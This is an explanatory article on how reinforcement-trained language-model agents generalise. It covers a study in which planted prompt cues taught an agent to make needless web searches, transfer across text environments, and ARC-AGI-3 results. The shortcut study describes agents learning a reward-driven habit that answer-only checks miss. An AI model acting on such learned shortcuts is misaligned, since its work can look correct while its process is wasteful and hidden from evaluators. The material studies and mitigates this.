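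Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. A pointless web search in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely, unless failed attempts contain such searches often enough to cancel the effect. If all eight attempts succeed, none is better than the average and the agent learns nothing from the task.

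### Planting a cue in the prompt

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether this kind of training teaches an agent to choose tools for the wrong reason. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter language model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code. It trained on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 math problems from the DeepMath dataset, where Python helps.

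In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. Three cues suggested searching: a made-up web-index label, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that answer from retrieved documents. The other three suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and a "code" tag. None of the six cues indicated whether a question needed a tool. Training lasted only 30 updates, or about two passes through the questions.

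The researchers then gave the agent each test question twice, once with the cue and once without. Searching the web doesn't help with the maths problems, so any extra searching when the cue is present suggests that the agent learned a shortcut. They also used GSM8K, a set of simpler maths problems that the agent had not trained on. The table shows how often agents searched when the cue had accompanied factual questions in training.

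| Cue | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points for agents trained on the same questions without one, so the habit came from training, not from the wording of the cue.

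A test that checked only final answers could easily have missed this. The web-index label lowered the agent's accuracy on GSM8K only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent could search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The answer-tag instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

### Which cues became shortcuts

The programming cues had no comparable effect. When they accompanied the maths problems in training, they raised the use of Python on factual questions by at most 5.2 points. The largest increase came from the opening line of a Python script, which had a similar effect on agents that had never trained with it.

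The agent might not have learned to use Python well enough, or the programming cues might have been weaker than the search cues. To find out which, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues, putting programming cues in the factual questions and search cues in the maths problems. The table gives the largest increase in needless tool calls for each combination.

| Questions with the cue in training | Cue suggests searching | Cue suggests programming |
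|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 39.2 points (searches) | 3.5 points (searches) |
| Maths problems | 2.2 points (Python) | 5.2 points (Python) |

Only one combination produced a strong shortcut. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on DeepMath. Yang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts formed only once the agent could use the tool reliably, and that a cue related to the tool made them much stronger.

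The conclusion about competence is less secure than the one about meaning. The researchers compared a tool that the agent learned to use with one that it did not, instead of varying its skill with a single tool, and each run used only one random seed. The result may also be due to improvement rather than competence. While accuracy on factual questions was rising, successful attempts probably contained more useful searches than failed ones, so GRPO reinforced searching in response to prompts that contained the cue. Python apparently did little to raise accuracy on DeepMath, so training would not have reinforced its use much.

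These explanations make different predictions for an agent that already searches perfectly. If competence is what matters, the agent should be especially prone to the shortcut. If improvement is what matters, the agent should learn almost nothing from the cue, because all its attempts succeed and so have zero advantage.

### Breaking the link between cue and tool

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of questions with the answer-tag instruction that were factual. Searching on DeepMath increased by 21.7 points when the share was 100%, 12.1 at 90%, and 11.7 at 80%, but did not increase at 70%. The drop looks like a threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because they tested only one cue, with one run per setting.

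In the cheese maze, the mouse usually learned the right goal under ordinary training once about 10% of levels were distinguishing ones. Here, the shortcut persisted even when 20% of the questions with the cue were maths problems. One possible reason is that the agent could search needlessly on these problems, answer correctly and still receive the full reward, whereas a mouse that ignored the cheese in a distinguishing level received no reward.

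The researchers therefore changed the reward, deducting 0.5 for every tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. This reduced the effect of the search cues to 0.3 points or less without lowering overall accuracy on the maths problems. The judge needed no information about the cue, but the designers had to know that needless tool calls were the problem. The comparison covers only maths, where searching is never necessary, so it does not by itself show whether the agents still searched when they needed to.

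### What pretraining changes about which cues are easy to learn

The form of the input, such as an object's position or colour channels, largely determines which cues a maze agent with random initial weights learns easily. For the language model, the meaning of a cue also mattered. The web-index label and the notebook header were both short pieces of text at the start of a question, and each accompanied every factual question in its run, but only the label led to much needless searching.

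Pretraining is a plausible reason, since ordinary text already connects web indexes with looking things up. To a network with random weights, both cues would be arbitrary strings, so neither should have much of an advantage. Before reinforcement learning, the model searched on at most 0.4% of the maths problems with a search cue, so pretraining had not taught it the shortcut. Pretraining seems instead to have provided an association that a small amount of reward could turn into the shortcut.

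Pretraining also makes the intended rule easier to learn, because the model can already recognise a maths problem. This may be why the model learned the shortcut only partially. Even with the web-index label, its search rate on GSM8K was 40%, whereas the mouse trained with cheese always in the corner generally ignored cheese elsewhere.

Useful skills depend on pretraining in a similar way. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer between tasks in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, but minimal benefit in areas with less coverage, such as abstract logic.

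### Training in one environment and testing in another

A planted cue isolates one kind of failure. Other researchers have changed the whole environment, which is closer to what happens when a company trains an agent on a few tasks and its customers use it for many others.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), household tasks (ALFWorld), a grid world (BabyAI) and crafting items in Minecraft (TextCraft). The larger model's score rose by an average of 41 points in the environment it had trained in, but only 3.4 in the others.

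Transfer was much better and far more consistent within an environment than across environments. For example, training on easy shopping tasks alone raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

| Trained in | Tested in | Smaller model, before and after | Larger model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | WebShop | 15.3 → 23.0 | 28.6 → 47.1 |
| BabyAI | WebShop | 15.3 → 28.4 | 28.6 → 10.3 |
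| BabyAI | ALFWorld | 13.2 → 4.5 | 26.6 → 28.1 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 |

Training on SearchQA improved performance on WebShop because the trained model picked out the important details of a shopping request, while the untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the search bar.

BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues attribute the larger model's decline to its dependence on that list. The agent had no reason to learn to act without the list, though the list is not quite a spurious cue, because using it was correct in BabyAI. But the smaller model nearly doubled its score on WebShop after the same kind of training, so the list cannot be the whole explanation. The order of training also mattered, as it did for the agents that learned to reach coloured shapes.

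Liu and colleagues obtained worse results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The model first learned from examples that covered every environment except Sokoban. Reinforcement learning in any one of the four environments then lowered its success rate in each of the other three. Training in WebShop, for example, raised success there by 28.7 percentage points but reduced it in ALFWorld from 21.9% to 17.0%. Without the examples, success in ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8%.

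Similarity between environments predicted transfer poorly. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet agents trained in Sokoban did better in SciWorld (13.0%) than agents trained in ALFWorld (10.0%). Liu and colleagues suggest that Sokoban preserves general skills better because its states contain more information and its solutions require more planning. They call this evidence indicative because it comes from only four environments.

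They tested the part about information by adding irrelevant text to the agent's observations in about half of its training attempts. A household scene might include a monitor showing a shopping page. For the agent trained in WebShop after the initial examples, this raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, above its rate before reinforcement learning. Total success in unseen environments rose in all six comparisons, although some individual results fell. The extra text forces the agent to pick out what matters, as the randomly coloured rectangles in CoinRun did.

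Both studies include agents trained in WebShop and tested in ALFWorld. Performance changed by +9.9 and −2.4 points for the two Qwen models, and by −4.9 and −15.0 points for the two versions of Llama. The studies also differed in their prompts and scoring, but the results vary too much to call any environment good or bad training for language models in general. All four models are small and date from 2024, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in the strongest current agents.

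### Games that no model has seen

Current models do far better on unfamiliar games than these results might suggest. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number people need on their first try. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline.

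In its standard test, the foundation lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In the other version, the model can use its provider's system for preserving its reasoning between moves. The table combines figures from Zeng and colleagues, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the results of December 4.

| Model | Results from | Standard test | With preserved reasoning |
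|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

When its reasoning was preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze-like game with guards. It then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

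*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition agent that tries short series of actions and records confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files. Like DeepMind's AdA, it stores what it learns about a new task in memory. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training its weights on the test games. Scores like this are strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules while it plays.

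The gap between the two versions of the test also shows how much scores depend on memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol from retaining its reasoning and condensing long histories. An agent can therefore score low in a new environment because it lost track of what it had discovered, rather than because it could not work out the rules.

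The scores are less useful for judging how much the test games differ from the models' training data. The individual games are new, but their format has been public since March, and developers could have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

The games also don't test for spurious cues from training, because nobody has arranged for a particular cue to earn reward in training and then stop working in the games. The nearest equivalent occurs within a game, when a rule that fits what the player has seen so far turns out to be wrong. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize lists this among the common failures of two earlier models, which scored below 0.5%. The models could identify the local effect of an action correctly but misunderstand how the game worked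 as a whole.

GPT-6 Astra evidently avoids or corrects most such mistakes, but they are easier to notice in the games, because a player with the wrong rule soon stops making progress. An agent that makes a needless web search gets no such signal if its answer is still correct. A model could therefore score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still have habits like those of Yang and colleagues' agents. A researcher could test this by adapting Mikulik's thought experiment about red exit doors to such games.

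In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the robustness of the model's abilities the key question and expects problems in open-ended tasks. There is some evidence of such problems in tests that the research organisation Epoch AI ran on six models, using tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. They may have fallen short because their training transferred poorly or because the tasks were hard. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing each model's results with its performance on equally difficult tasks of a kind it had trained on.
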